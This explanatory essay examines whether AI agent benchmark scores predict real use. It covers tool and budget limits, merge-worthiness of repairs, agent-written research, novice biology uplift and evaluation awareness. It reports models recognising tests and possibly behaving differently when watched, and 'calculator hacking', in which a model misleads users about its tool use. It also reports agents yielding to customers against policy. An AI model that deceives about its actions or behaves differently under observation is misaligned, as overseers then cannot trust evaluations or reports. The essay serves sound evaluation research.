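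The manager's bugs are a new task, so the public table has no column for them. She could add one by running several agents on her 50 old bugs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, and running eight agents on her bugs would take 400 attempted repairs. That might be worthwhile if she wanted to screen dozens of agents. If she has already narrowed the choice to two, she can run both on the 50 bugs in only 100 attempts, without assuming anything about how scores on other benchmarks relate to performance on hers.

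## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

If the manager tests an agent on 50 of her company's old bugs, the cases will resemble her future ones about as closely as she can arrange. The agent's score could still be misleading. In use, the agent may have a smaller budget or different tools, and her engineers may want a repair to do more than pass the tests. The agent may also behave differently when nothing about the task looks like a test.

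### Tools, time and budget

A score shows whether an agent succeeded but not how. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should also read an agent's logs, which record what it was given, what it did and what it produced. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a branch of the code, but the second would do far more damage at a company that used it.

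Logs can also show conditions that held an agent back. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. If the manager's agent will have a tool at work that was missing from the test, the test score understates how well the agent will do for her.

They also reread conversations from τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. After setting aside tasks with faulty instructions or grading, they looked at 13 tasks in which the customer presses for something the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. That ratio is imprecise because it comes from only 13 tasks. Still, the difference would matter to an airline with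 many persistent customers, and the overall score doesn't show it.

Evaluators also limit how many tokens an agent can use, and it may run out before it finishes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual. These were the average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain |
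|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on only 12 problems. On those problems, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A small budget can therefore hide progress between model generations.

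Some of these gains would be hard to get in use. The researchers let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a problem as solved if any of them was right. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. At the company, the agent won't get this feedback until an engineer has checked the repair, and no engineer will check 999 versions.

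Raising an agent's token limit may not help, even if the agent often runs out. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made little difference. The manager could raise the limit in her own test to see whether it matters, then compare agents at the budget she will pay for.

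### Repairs that pass the tests but not the review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would decline about half of the SWE-bench repairs that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing who or what had written them. They would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time.

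On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the bugs, and the maintainers would have merged repairs for about 21%. Dividing 21% by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness gives 31%, a little over half of 56%. If the manager's engineers were as strict as these maintainers, they would accept only about 150 of the agent's 400 passing repairs, but also only about 270 of 400 repairs by human programmers. The earlier estimate of 200 roughly allows for this strictness.

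The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human programmers usually can. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable fixes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

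Some newer benchmarks score code against reviewers' standards. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds separate tests for requirements that maintainers raised during code review, and finds that many repairs pass the ordinary tests but fail these. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for FrontierCode and defined what makes a change acceptable in their own projects, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes scoring that covers style and project conventions as well as behaviour. These benchmarks should predict acceptance better than ordinary tests do, but the manager's engineers may have standards that no maintainer wrote down.

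### Research that ran but did not persuade

In open-ended research, nobody can write a complete set of tests in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and credits for computing hardware. For each question, researchers who had written the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

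The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A benchmark that checked only whether the experiments ran would not have detected this error.

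A bigger budget probably wouldn't have helped, since both agents left more than half their money for model use unspent. They also settled on an approach too early. One planned to explore for 42 hours but stopped after 5. An automated reviewer never recommended accepting their drafts, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model made many of the same mistakes, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one model or one set of tools, but it comes from only two research questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. No one asked human researchers to do the same work in six days, so there is no equivalent of the 68%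 baseline for maintainers.

Even people who work on AI research and evaluation had trouble predicting which part of the job would go wrong. The researchers had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but they didn't.

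### Written biology tests and laboratory work

A system can also do well on a test and still give its users little help. Language models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, which raised concern that they could help novices do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this concern with a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

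Researchers assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a participant was in. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks, and 4 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 without them (6.6%) did.

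The models may still have made a difference. If one more person in the group with models had succeeded, the rates would have been almost equal. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

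The trial is more informative about how many novices succeed with such help. Four of 77 people succeeded, so a 95% interval for the true rate extends only to about 13%. That is below both the 40.4% the researchers had planned for and the 27% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. The written scores were therefore a poor guide to how often novices would finish the work in eight weeks.

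The models may still have helped with parts of it. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference could just about be due to chance. People with models also tended to get further through each task. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

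Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks and use the right technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Better training for participants might have improved the results, as might models newer than the mid-2025 ones used in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that could happen.

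### When a system recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers can measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or looking for differences in its internal activity between tests and real use. These methods can give very different figures.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took the last approach with six models. It fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas, to each model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones. When given one test prompt and one real prompt, each model's best probe ranked the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activity therefore contains information about the difference, but this doesn't show that the information affects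 their behaviour.

Written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an experimental OpenAI training run. The share of test cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run. The model may have become better at recognising tests, or just more likely to write down what it had already recognised.

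Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in tests and in real ChatGPT conversations:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning says it is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
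| The model's reasoning discusses how it is overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row shows how well a model recognises tests when it is looking for them, not how often it noticed them while working. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. The measure also depends on which transcripts researchers compare. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 413 transcripts from tests, mostly chats, and 333 from real use, which include a larger share of coding sessions. Someone who called every chat a test and every coding session real use would classify 62% of the transcripts correctly. Looking at chats and coding sessions separately avoids this problem.

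Not all tests stand out this much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. The exception was a set of jailbreak tests, in which a user tries to get the model to break its safety rules. In these tests, the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which may be useful for a model to notice.

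Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that remarks about being tested have limited effect on behaviour. It also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they didn't. But evaluators can't assume that a new model will behave like the majority. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

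Running more tests of the same recognisable kind doesn't help. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 2% of the cases it doesn't, and that it recognises 99% of the tests. The rate in the tests is then

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%.

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%.

With 100,000 tests, the evaluator could measure the 0.12% to within about 0.02 percentage points. Like the student who timed ten thousand small pendulum swings, she would be very sure of a figure 16 times too low.

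Making tests more realistic can help, but only to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the environment, such as an implausible set of files, from clues in the task itself. An evaluator can replace the files, but some of the risks she wants to test arise only in high-stakes work that people don't yet give to AI systems. A model given such work could reasonably suspect a test even if the files look realistic.

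### Forecasts from real conversations

Another approach is to start from what users have already asked. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this use, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
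3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use a judge model to count each kind of misbehaviour in the replies, and treat the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare.

GPT-5.2 showed far less evaluation awareness in these simulated conversations than in traditional tests. On all three measures, the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

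The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, covered some of the same kinds. For those kinds, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing tests were right 54% of the time.

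Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast that nothing will change can also have a high correlation if some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with that forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no more accurate on average. Of the 11 kinds that changed a lot, it was closer for 8, but an evaluator can't know in advance which kinds those will be.

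The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated software and the real product. For some kinds of misbehaviour, these errors partly cancelled those caused by the change in conversations, as the two faults in the groundwater model did.

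The GPT-5.4 forecasts came close to being genuine predictions. The researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates, but had updated their method after the model's release. The same judge graded both sets of replies. If it misses half of the deception in each set, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while both are half the true rate.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues simulated coding work inside OpenAI by having another model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original code and records of earlier responses. When a model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the imitation was realistic, but it doesn't show that forecasts for such agents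 are accurate.

Outsiders rarely have a company's private conversations. When the forecasts were made from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The manager has her own company's records, so she could run the agent on last month's bug reports, exactly as customers wrote them and with the tools it will have at work. Her engineers could then decide which repairs they would accept. If they apply the same standard during the agent's first month of real work, she can see how far off her forecast was.

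Rare failures are hard to forecast even this way. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. In the manager's case, if the agent deletes something important in 1% of its repairs, there is a 60% chance that a test on 50 bugs won't show it.
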